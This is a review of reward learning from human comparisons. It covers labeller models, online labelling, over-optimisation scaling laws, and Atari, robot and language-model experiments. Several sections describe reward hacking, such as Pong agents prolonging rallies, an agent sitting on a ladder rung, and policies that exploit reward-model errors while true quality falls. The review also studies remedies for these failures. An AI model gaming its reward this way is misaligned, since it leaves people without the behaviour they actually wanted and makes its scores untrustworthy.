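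In practice, errors may not help much here. Under the plain formula, a labeller would prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9, so distinguishing the two prizes would take thousands of answers about a single pair. Skalse and colleagues say that the result depends heavily on infinite data and on the exact form of the errors. They also show that comparisons do not constrain the reward of steps that are impossible in the training environment, so that reward remains undetermined if the environment changes and such steps become possible.

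With finite data, the fit may also divide a clip's score oddly among its steps. Nayak and colleagues therefore penalized large or abruptly changing rewards, and this penalty did well in their robot study.

### Do people add up rewards?

The method so far assumes that a labeller judges a clip only by the rewards inside it, which Knox and colleagues doubt. They compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has a higher summed reward because it contains no damage yet, but they expect most people to prefer the second.

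They propose that people judge how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best possible ones. Let V(s) be the highest total reward obtainable from situation s onwards. When chance plays no part, the *regret* of a clip is:

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the destination is 5 steps away, so V(start) is −5. After two steps towards it, R is −2 and V(end) is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. After two steps away from it, R is still −2 but V(end) is −7, so the regret is 4. The summed rewards are equal, so the original formula gives each clip a probability of 0.5. Putting the difference in regret into the same formula gives the clip that moves towards the destination a probability of 0.982. When luck is involved, the main version of regret depends on the decision instead of the outcome, so buying a lottery ticket can be a mistake even if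 it wins.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known rewards, expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. They then calculated the average loss for each model of choice:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

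Regret predicts people's choices better, but neither model predicts them well. When the difference in summed reward was held fixed, the change in V from start to end still correlated with those choices, which is more direct evidence that people consider more than the reward within the clip. The regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often with roughly 20 to 90 comparisons. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually scored a little higher.

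The regret model assumes that the labeller can recognise the best possible play, which *SP3O* criticises as unrealistic when nobody has told them what it is. The model is also harder to fit, because V depends on the reward function and changes with every new guess at it. *SP3O* instead assumes that people imagine the policy they are watching carrying on as before. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value that the labeller expects from the end of the clip onwards. They show that an agent can then infer the person's goals, whatever the person believes about the future.

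| Model | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | R |
| Regret, without chance | R + V(end) − V(start), with V for the best possible play |
| *SP3O* | R + an estimate of what the observed policy will earn next |
| Bootstrapped return | R + the value the labeller expects after the clip |

The last three scores depend on what the labeller knows or believes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that beliefs about the agent's abilities also shape the labeller's answers. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that the reward function can treat a misunderstanding of how the environment works as a preference. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a floor is slippery may prefer clips of a robot avoiding it, and the model may then learn that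 the floor itself is bad.

One way to avoid the dispute between regret and summed reward is to compare whole runs. The two give the same predictions if both runs start in the same situation, continue to the end and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs for this reason, although this makes it harder to work out which steps made one run better than the other. Another way is to train labellers to judge by the preference model in use, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did.

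### Mistaking value for reward

If people do look ahead, the standard fit may treat a step towards a goal as a goal in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

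They use an example with only three situations to show how much damage a small confusion can do. In a waiting area, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave has a small chance of success. Leaving takes it to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the waiting area.

Suppose the goal pays 100 points and an attempt to leave succeeds 1 per cent of the time. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 points per step, the best possible average. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the stepping stone 5 points instead of −1. Under this model, moving on earns about 1.03 points per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and loses 1 real point per step, the worst possible average. The 5 points are a twentieth of the goal's reward, but the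 agent can collect them at every step and can reach the goal only rarely.

The standard fit can produce a wrong reward function even when labellers answer honestly. Marklund and colleagues prove that if labellers compare single steps from the same situation and choose by bootstrapped return, the fitted reward function is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the fitted function is a mixture of reward and value, which they argue is still enough to cause severe failures.

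In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the reward model rewarded being there. This risk is greatest when the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it that loses real reward, or earns none, is easy to repeat. The risk is lower for a robot whose task is to run to the right, because it earns the real reward for as long as it runs.

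### Why the simple model often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the summed-reward formula has worked so often despite these objections. If people choose by regret but the model is fitted as if they chose by summed reward, it learns the *optimal advantage* of each step, which is the negative of its regret. In the delivery example, a step towards the destination gets 0 and a step away gets −2.

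Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leads to the same best policies as using the real reward function. The best action in every situation earns 0 and any other action earns less, so a policy can reach the maximum total of 0 only by always choosing a best action. The agent also learns faster, because it finds out immediately whether a step was good instead of having to reach the destination first. In simulations, agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the real reward, but more slowly than from the exact advantage.

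A similar effect can occur even when the labeller only adds up rewards. Christiano and colleagues used a simulated labeller that did this, and found that the reward model gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

The result of Knox and colleagues and the stepping-stone example seem to conflict because they make different assumptions about the labeller. Regret subtracts the value of the situation in which the clip starts, so it measures progress. Staying on the stepping stone loses a point and brings the goal no closer, so its advantage is negative. Bootstrapped return doesn't subtract the starting value, so a clip can score well just because the agent is in a good position throughout. Whether the simple formula is safe therefore depends partly on whether labellers judge progress or position. The 2022 human test doesn't settle this, because its check for influences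 beyond summed reward combined the start and end values into one quantity.

Even if people judge by regret, the learned advantage is only an estimate, and its errors matter most when the agent can repeat them. If the estimated rewards around some loop add up to more than zero, the agent can circle it forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will always try to end the run, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs, comparing the usual method with taking the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Extending clips past the end of a run, with zero reward, brought the estimates for the best actions closer to zero but did not remove the problem. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that it is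 safe to rely on the summed-reward model.

The choice between the two models currently matters less for chatbots. Training usually treats each answer as a separate decision, and Knox and colleagues show that the same code then works whether its output represents reward or advantage. The choice matters more when people judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that someone comparing two incomplete solutions often prefers the one that seems likely to lead to a correct answer, even though neither has earned any reward yet.

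## Training the agent while labels keep arriving

A researcher could collect all the comparisons first, then fit the reward model, and only then train the policy on it. Christiano and colleagues instead ran three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts and learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from recordings of this behaviour and sends them to a labeller.
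3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, and the updated version takes over the scoring.

Labelling, reward model training and policy training run without waiting for each other. While a contractor spends four seconds on a pair, the policy keeps training on the current reward model. On Atari, the reward model trained on about one answer for every ten steps the agent took, or about five million over a run of 50 million steps. There were only a few thousand distinct answers, so it trained on the same ones many times.

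The order in which the reward model and the agent train matters only at the beginning. An agent that trains on an unfitted reward model may learn bad behaviour it can't later unlearn, so the Atari reward model was trained for 200 passes over the first comparisons before the agent started learning.

### A reward that moves

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays the same. Here the reward model changes during training, so the same action can receive a reward of 0.5 in the morning and −0.2 in the afternoon. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose *policy-gradient methods*, which other researchers had already used successfully with changing rewards. These methods adjust the policy directly from its recent behaviour, so scores from old versions of the reward model soon stop mattering.

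An algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience would keep using outdated rewards after the reward model changed. PEBBLE, a later method of this kind, recalculates the stored rewards whenever the model changes, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe in *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour.

A changing reward also calls for more exploration. An agent that has settled on one way of moving rarely tries others, so it may never try the one that the new reward model favours. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues added an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. This was the only setting of the learning algorithm that they changed from its usual value for these tasks. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so rescaling the rewards also kept it from drifting between refits.

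On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers. Without this limit, new answers would make up a shrinking share of the training data, even though they are the ones about what the agent does now. Once a run had collected 3,500 answers, the model no longer trained on the first 500, which were about the untrained policy.

### Labels from the start only

Christiano and colleagues tested whether labels have to keep arriving by collecting all of them at the beginning of training in some runs. The agents in those runs did badly, even with a simulated labeller that made no mistakes.

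In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, so they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained agent misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so its clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. If a reward function only penalises misses, an agent can maximise it by prolonging the rally indefinitely.

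Training moves the agent away from the behaviour people have compared. The reward model's scores for unfamiliar behaviour are unreliable, some too high and some too low, and reinforcement learning steers the policy towards behaviour whose scores are too high. The agent then scores highly on the reward model without doing what people wanted, which is called *reward exploitation* or reward hacking. Fresh labels can correct this. For example, if an agent has learned to prolong rallies instead of winning points, a labeller who compares an endless rally with a won point will choose the won point.

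Researchers now call the two arrangements *offline* and *online*. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines offline training as relying on a fixed set of comparisons, and online training as using the current policy to produce new pairs and updating both networks with the answers.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules on a nine-billion-parameter language model. In the offline version, all the labels were for answers from the starting policy. A periodic version retrained both networks from their starting points after every 25,600 labels, and an online version updated them after every 64. These two versions did much better than the offline one. The best method, which was online and also chose informative pairs, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with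 200,000.

Part of that tenfold saving comes from the choice of pairs rather than the timing. A larger reward model both provided the labels and evaluated the final results. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

Asghari and colleagues found that performance under earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. In their method, the learning signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats a rival, minus one half. If that probability is 0.7, the answer gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Adding a small positive number, such as 0.01, to both signals prevented the collapse. Returning to an earlier version of the policy or learning more slowly also helped, but gave worse final results.

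### Measuring over-optimisation

Pong shows that a policy can exploit its reward model, but not how far training can safely go. Measuring that limit with human labellers would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters as a simulated labeller, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised answers against the smaller models. At every stage they could check the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

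They measured how far the policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting policy:

KL = average of ln(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new and the starting policy give to an answer, and the average is over answers from the new policy. If the two policies are identical, KL is zero. With d for the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting policy's average:

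- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β ln d)
- best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)

In *best-of-n*, the policy itself doesn't change. It produces n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The constant α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. Both have to be estimated from experiments. With made-up values of 1 and 0.2, best-of-n gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
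|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers and then falls, while the reward model's own score for the chosen answer keeps rising. This fall in the gold score is called *over-optimisation*. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing results.

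Random error in the reward model would not produce such a fall. Suppose the model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean then has a true reward 1 point above the mean. Choosing answers with higher scores would still raise the true reward, by half as much as the score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

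More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but reward models of every size predicted little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same labels did not. Larger reward models were also less prone to over-optimisation. Policy size made little difference, as the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

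A common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments it worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but the gold score at any given KL was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

The experiments cannot detect cases where the labels differ from what people want, because the gold model is correct by definition. The gold model and the smaller models also belonged to the same family of networks, so they may all miss things that people would notice.

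The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that adjust a language model directly from comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Some imperfect reward models do not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks every answer correctly. The curve depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation moves towards.

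### Low error is not enough

An obvious check is to test the reward model on held-back comparisons and train the policy only if it predicts them well. Fluri and colleagues proved that low error on comparisons does not guarantee a good policy. A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to explain why. A language model can give three answers to a prompt:

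| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward ranks A and B correctly relative to each other but misranks C against both. Among pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, 7.5 per cent include C, so the reward model ranks 92.5 per cent correctly. But a policy that maximises this reward always answers C, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40. If C had a starting probability of 0.2 per cent, the reward model would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, and full optimisation would still produce a policy that always answers C.

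In this example, more labels might eventually correct the score for C. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels may not be enough if they all concern the starting policy. A network usually can't match people's preferences exactly, so the fit gives up accuracy on rare behaviour to gain accuracy on common behaviour. Unlimited labels then give the best fit for what the starting policy does, but the trained policy behaves differently, and a different fit would suit it better.

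Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the largest possible gain is:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy move further increases the risk of over-optimisation without increasing the possible gain. The limit on KL should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by about a quarter.

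Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 labels from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For their smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain and ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the test hardly separates the two. It does rule out growth in proportion to M, which explained 57 per cent. The bound assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, so it leaves open how much more a researcher could gain by using earlier labels to choose new pairs.

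### A new agent on a finished reward model

An agent trained alongside its reward model may do well even if that model is poor, because new labels keep correcting the errors the agent runs into. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing the finished reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues had briefly used the same test on Atari in 2018.

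In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied the original agent's training from one million steps to eight million and kept the number of comparisons the same. With longer training, the original agent ran better but the new agents did worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that this happened because nearly all the clips from the longest training showed good running, so the reward model had few examples of the stages between falling about and running well, which a new agent has to pass through. They did not find the same effect of training time in a simpler task.

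That simpler task had two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely entered the outer room, so the labels barely constrained its reward, and single reward models sometimes gave it a high value by accident. Some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models lowered these accidental values, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. Averaging barely changed the original agents' performance, so evaluating only those agents would have missed its benefit.

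These experiments used simulated labellers and simple reward functions, but they suggest that a reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers may suit the current agent and lose what an untrained agent would need. McKinney and colleagues did not test this.

### Collecting labels in rounds

Language model developers often collect labels in rounds, because refitting after every few answers is awkward when people are doing the labelling. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by:

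β × d × ln k

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated labeller and small language models. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough, but after four rounds it stayed positive, although some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

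The best results came from fitting each new reward model to the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version. Keeping old labels helped partly by adding data, since a mix of old and new labels did only slightly better than the same number of new labels. Restarting mattered because an over-optimised policy was hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a better reward model.

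This is the opposite of the 2017 Atari procedure, which dropped old labels and kept training the same policy. But Wolf and colleagues let the policy train for 6,000 steps of the learning algorithm between batches of labels. In the 2017 procedure, new labels arrived throughout training, which probably gave the policy less time to go wrong before it was corrected.

### Signs and remedies

The clearest warning sign is that the predicted reward keeps rising but people do not prefer the new behaviour. To check for this, a researcher can pair clips from the current policy with clips from an earlier version and ask labellers which they prefer, without telling them which policy produced each clip. If the reward model predicts that they will choose the current policy 80 per cent of the time, but they choose it in 104 of 200 pairs (52 per cent, with a margin of error of about seven points), there is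 no evidence of improvement and the prediction is far off.

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Predicted reward rises but fresh comparisons do not improve | Return to the last version people preferred, label the newer behaviour, refit the reward model and restart the policy |
| The reward model predicts fresh answers much worse than held-back older ones | Refit it with fresh answers, or give more weight to the old ones that resemble current behaviour |
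| The reward models in an ensemble increasingly disagree about current behaviour | Label those clips first, and meanwhile train on the lowest of the predicted rewards |
| KL passes the point where earlier runs peaked | Stop, or strengthen the KL penalty |
| A new agent fails on the frozen reward model | Add comparisons of poor and middling behaviour, and average several reward models |

An average score can hide a gap between predicted and gold rewards. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two rewards, and found that they diverged again when the policy had moved far from its starting point, even in later rounds. Labellers should therefore see some of the highest-scoring outputs as well as a random sample.

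When new labels are too expensive, Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old ones. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to give one answer in a pair and twice as likely to give the other, that comparison gets a weight of six. They refit the reward model with these weights at intervals during training, and report better summaries and chatbot answers than with standard training. The method has few relevant comparisons to reweight when the policy produces behaviour that is almost absent from the old data, and a few very large weights make the fit unstable.

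Two other recent methods update the reward model as the policy changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a reward model fitted to old comparisons and adapts it to the current policy's answers during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses the policy's internal activations to detect over-optimisation and update the reward model, since these activations differed clearly between over-optimised and normal answers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy using a set of plausible reward functions, so that it depends less on the errors of any one.

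*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits on how far the policy moves with changes to the reward, because limiting the policy does not fix a bad reward model, and even an improved one can still fail if the policy is optimized strongly enough against it.

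## What the experiments achieved with real and simulated labellers

The 2017 experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all of which came with a reward function. Christiano and colleagues could therefore compare agents trained on this true reward with agents trained on comparisons. Some comparisons came from people and some from a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. If agents trained on simulated comparisons do worse than agents trained on the true reward, the loss comes from learning through comparisons. Any further loss with human comparisons comes from the way people answer.

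### Robot tasks

For each robot, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 700 human comparisons and on 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated ones. With 700 comparisons, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained in the ordinary way on all eight tasks, although their progress was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they performed slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from, because it also gave points for behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

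Human comparisons were usually a little less useful than simulated ones. Depending on the task, one human comparison was between half as useful as a simulated comparison and equally useful. The exception was the task with Ant, a four-legged robot, where the agent did significantly better with human labels, partly because the contractors had instructions to prefer an upright robot. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

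The evidence from human labellers is limited. Each human curve shows a single run, while the other curves average five, so a small gap between them could be due to chance. Because time was short, one of the paper's authors labelled Reacher and Cheetah, and outsiders labelled the other six tasks. The authors also did the labelling for the backflip and for a Cheetah that learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues altered the benchmark slightly by removing the standard reward functions' penalty for large motor forces, because a person watching a video can't see force.

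### Atari games

The Atari games were harder. With simulated labels, the results against ordinary training were:

| Game | Result with simulated labels |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Q\*bert | Came near it eventually, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders | Never matched it, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never matched it; scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels |
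| Enduro | Learned with difficulty, as did ordinary training |

The human runs used 5,500 comparisons per game. On most games they did about as well as runs with the same number of simulated comparisons, or slightly worse, and they often did about as well as runs with 3,300 simulated comparisons, 40 per cent fewer. The human results again come from a single run per game, while the others are averaged over three runs.

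Christiano and colleagues give three possible reasons for the shortfall. People make mistakes, different contractors working on the same run may apply different standards, and their labels arrive at an uneven pace. The uneven pace is an organisational problem that would affect even a perfect labeller who kept the same hours. The clearest failure was in Q\*bert, where the agent got stuck on the first level.

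In Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons outperformed one trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm, A3C. Agents score by overtaking other cars, which an untrained agent rarely does by chance, so the true reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Simulated labels have the same problem, because they don't distinguish between two clips without any overtaking. People tended to prefer the clip in which the car made some progress towards overtaking, and the agent could learn from that. However, it only reached about the level that another algorithm, DQN, achieves on the true reward. Human labels made up for weak exploration here, and an algorithm that explores better needs that help less.

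### Adding demonstrations

Labels cannot help much if the agent never does anything worth comparing. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to solve this by first training the agent to copy recorded human games. The agent then trained on comparisons, much as in the 2017 work. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, and shorter schedules used a half, a quarter or a sixth of that.

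In some runs, a program also created labels by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the recordings and marking the latter as better. This added two labels for every early comparison without any extra labelling by people.

The experiments used six of the seven 2017 games, leaving out Space Invaders because no recordings of it were available, and added three games in which exploration is especially hard. Most labels were simulated, and the rest came from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning.

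| Game | Effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons | Human labels compared with simulated ones |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Little | Better |
| Breakout | Little | Clearly worse |
| Enduro | Harmful | Similar |
| Pong | Little | Clearly worse |
| Q\*bert | Large benefit | Similar |
| Seaquest | Little, possibly harmful | Similar |
| Hero | Large benefit | Similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress without them | Clearly worse |
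| Private Eye | No progress without them | Similar |

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro the agents became better than people, which imitation alone could not achieve. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and a fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, gave much of the benefit.

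Demonstrations helped only as far as the demonstrator played well. They did harm in Enduro, probably because the expert was relatively poor. In Breakout, the automatic labels lowered the score because the people in the recordings never used the best tactic, sending the ball through a gap so that it bounces around behind the wall of blocks. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation, unless the automatic labels were added.

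### Why human labels failed in some games

Ibarz and colleagues tried to separate four reasons an agent can score badly: the reward model may not fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the labeller may make mistakes, or the labeller may want something other than a high game score. Only the first two can happen with a perfect simulated labeller. Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward and found that the two agreed reasonably well in most games with simulated labels, so a poor fit was not the main problem.

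With human labels, the plots differed by game. In Q\*bert, the agent earns points for each tile it covers. Over 25 steps, the reward model didn't distinguish between covering one tile and two, but over 1,000 steps it agreed well with the score. Hero showed a similar pattern. Missing such details did little harm because they averaged out.

Labelling errors did not average out in Montezuma's Revenge. People marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. That is a reasonable view of good play, but it differs from what the benchmark measures. Ibarz and colleagues also found that performance in the game was very sensitive to wrong labels when a simulated labeller gave a set share of wrong answers.

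The labellers also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction. People had succeeded in Enduro by rewarding progress, but here it often created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent collects learned reward by repeating something useless, like the agent that stayed at the top of the ladder. They conclude that demonstrations guide exploration more reliably.

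They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. Although this agent had a finished reward model from the start, it never did significantly better than the original agent. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed. When labels kept arriving during training, reward exploitation never lasted. In some of those runs the score still fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors.

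### Simulated labellers with human-like faults

A perfect simulated labeller is too easy a test, but people are too slow and expensive for trying out dozens of variations. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons, proposed a compromise: a simulated labeller with adjustable faults. Its general form adds two settings, β and γ, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

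P(left) = exp(β × S_left) / (exp(β × S_left) + exp(β × S_right))

S is the clip's true reward, with each step weighted by γ raised to the number of steps remaining in the clip. With γ at 1, all steps count equally. The constant β sets how reliable the labeller is: at zero it guesses, and as β grows it approaches perfection. Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time:

| Labeller | Fault |
|---|---|
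| Noisy | β = 1, so it errs mostly on close pairs: it picks the better clip 62% of the time if the scores differ by 0.5, and 95% if they differ by 3 |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers, however easy the pair |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9, so a step 20 steps before the end counts 12% as much as the last one |
| Tie-giving | Calls a tie when the rewards are close |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when neither clip earns enough reward |

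*RIME* (2024), a later study of learning from noisy labels, reuses the perfect, mistaken and tie-giving labellers and gives the rule for ties. Two clips tie if their rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length. For example, if the policy earns 500 points in a run of 1,000 steps, it averages 25 over a 50-step clip, and any difference below 2.5 is a tie. As the policy improves, larger differences count as ties.

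Lee and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. Wrong answers did the most harm, as both methods worked fairly well with the perfect, tie-giving and skipping labellers but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs led to better results than perfect answers. This supports giving people a "tie" and a "can't tell" key, since a forced choice between two equally good clips is close to random. Softening every stored answer, for example from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05), is a common remedy for wrong labels, but it did not help.

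On the same four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed worked better than choosing at random, even though it produced more ties. Ibarz and colleagues had seen no benefit from this 2017 selection rule in Atari, so its value seems to depend on the task.

The noisy and mistaken labellers err at random, and one who reverses one answer in ten still favours the better clip nine times out of ten. The tie-giving and skipping labellers follow fixed rules for withholding a choice, but they never pick the worse clip. Only the short-sighted labeller consistently favours the worse clip in certain pairs. Unlike the people who penalised dying in Montezuma's Revenge, none of these labellers bases its choices on anything the true reward leaves out. The benchmark can therefore show whether a method tolerates careless labelling, but not what happens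 when people disagree with the reward function.

### Human and simulated labels in 2026

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) write in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that most robotics research on learning from comparisons still uses simulated labellers to save money, with people judging only a few demonstrations of unusual behaviour. They add that a labeller who never makes mistakes may be a worse teacher of real preferences.

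Some recent studies do include a direct comparison. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) started from as few as ten labelled pairs. They used a network trained on videos of everyday activities to find unlabelled pairs that looked similar, and a program copied the labels to thousands of them. The policy then learned from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. They used existing human labels for the walking robots and asked four people from outside robotics to label the robot-arm tasks.

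The table below shows normalised scores for the walking robots and success rates (in per cent) for the arm tasks. The last column comes from a separate test by Luu and colleagues in which every step had a reward of zero, so the policy learned only from the recordings.

| Task | Simulated labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
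| Walker, recordings from early training | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, half expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

On average, human labels improved on zero reward by almost nine tenths as much as simulated labels did. On the four arm tasks, there was practically no difference between the two. The exception is Walker with expert recordings, where the agent did worse with human labels than with no reward information at all. Half of those recordings already show expert walking, so the labels could hardly improve the agent's performance but could make it much worse. The table also leaves out a second set of Hopper recordings, for which Luu and colleagues used human labels in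 their main experiments because simulated ones remained ineffective even in large numbers.

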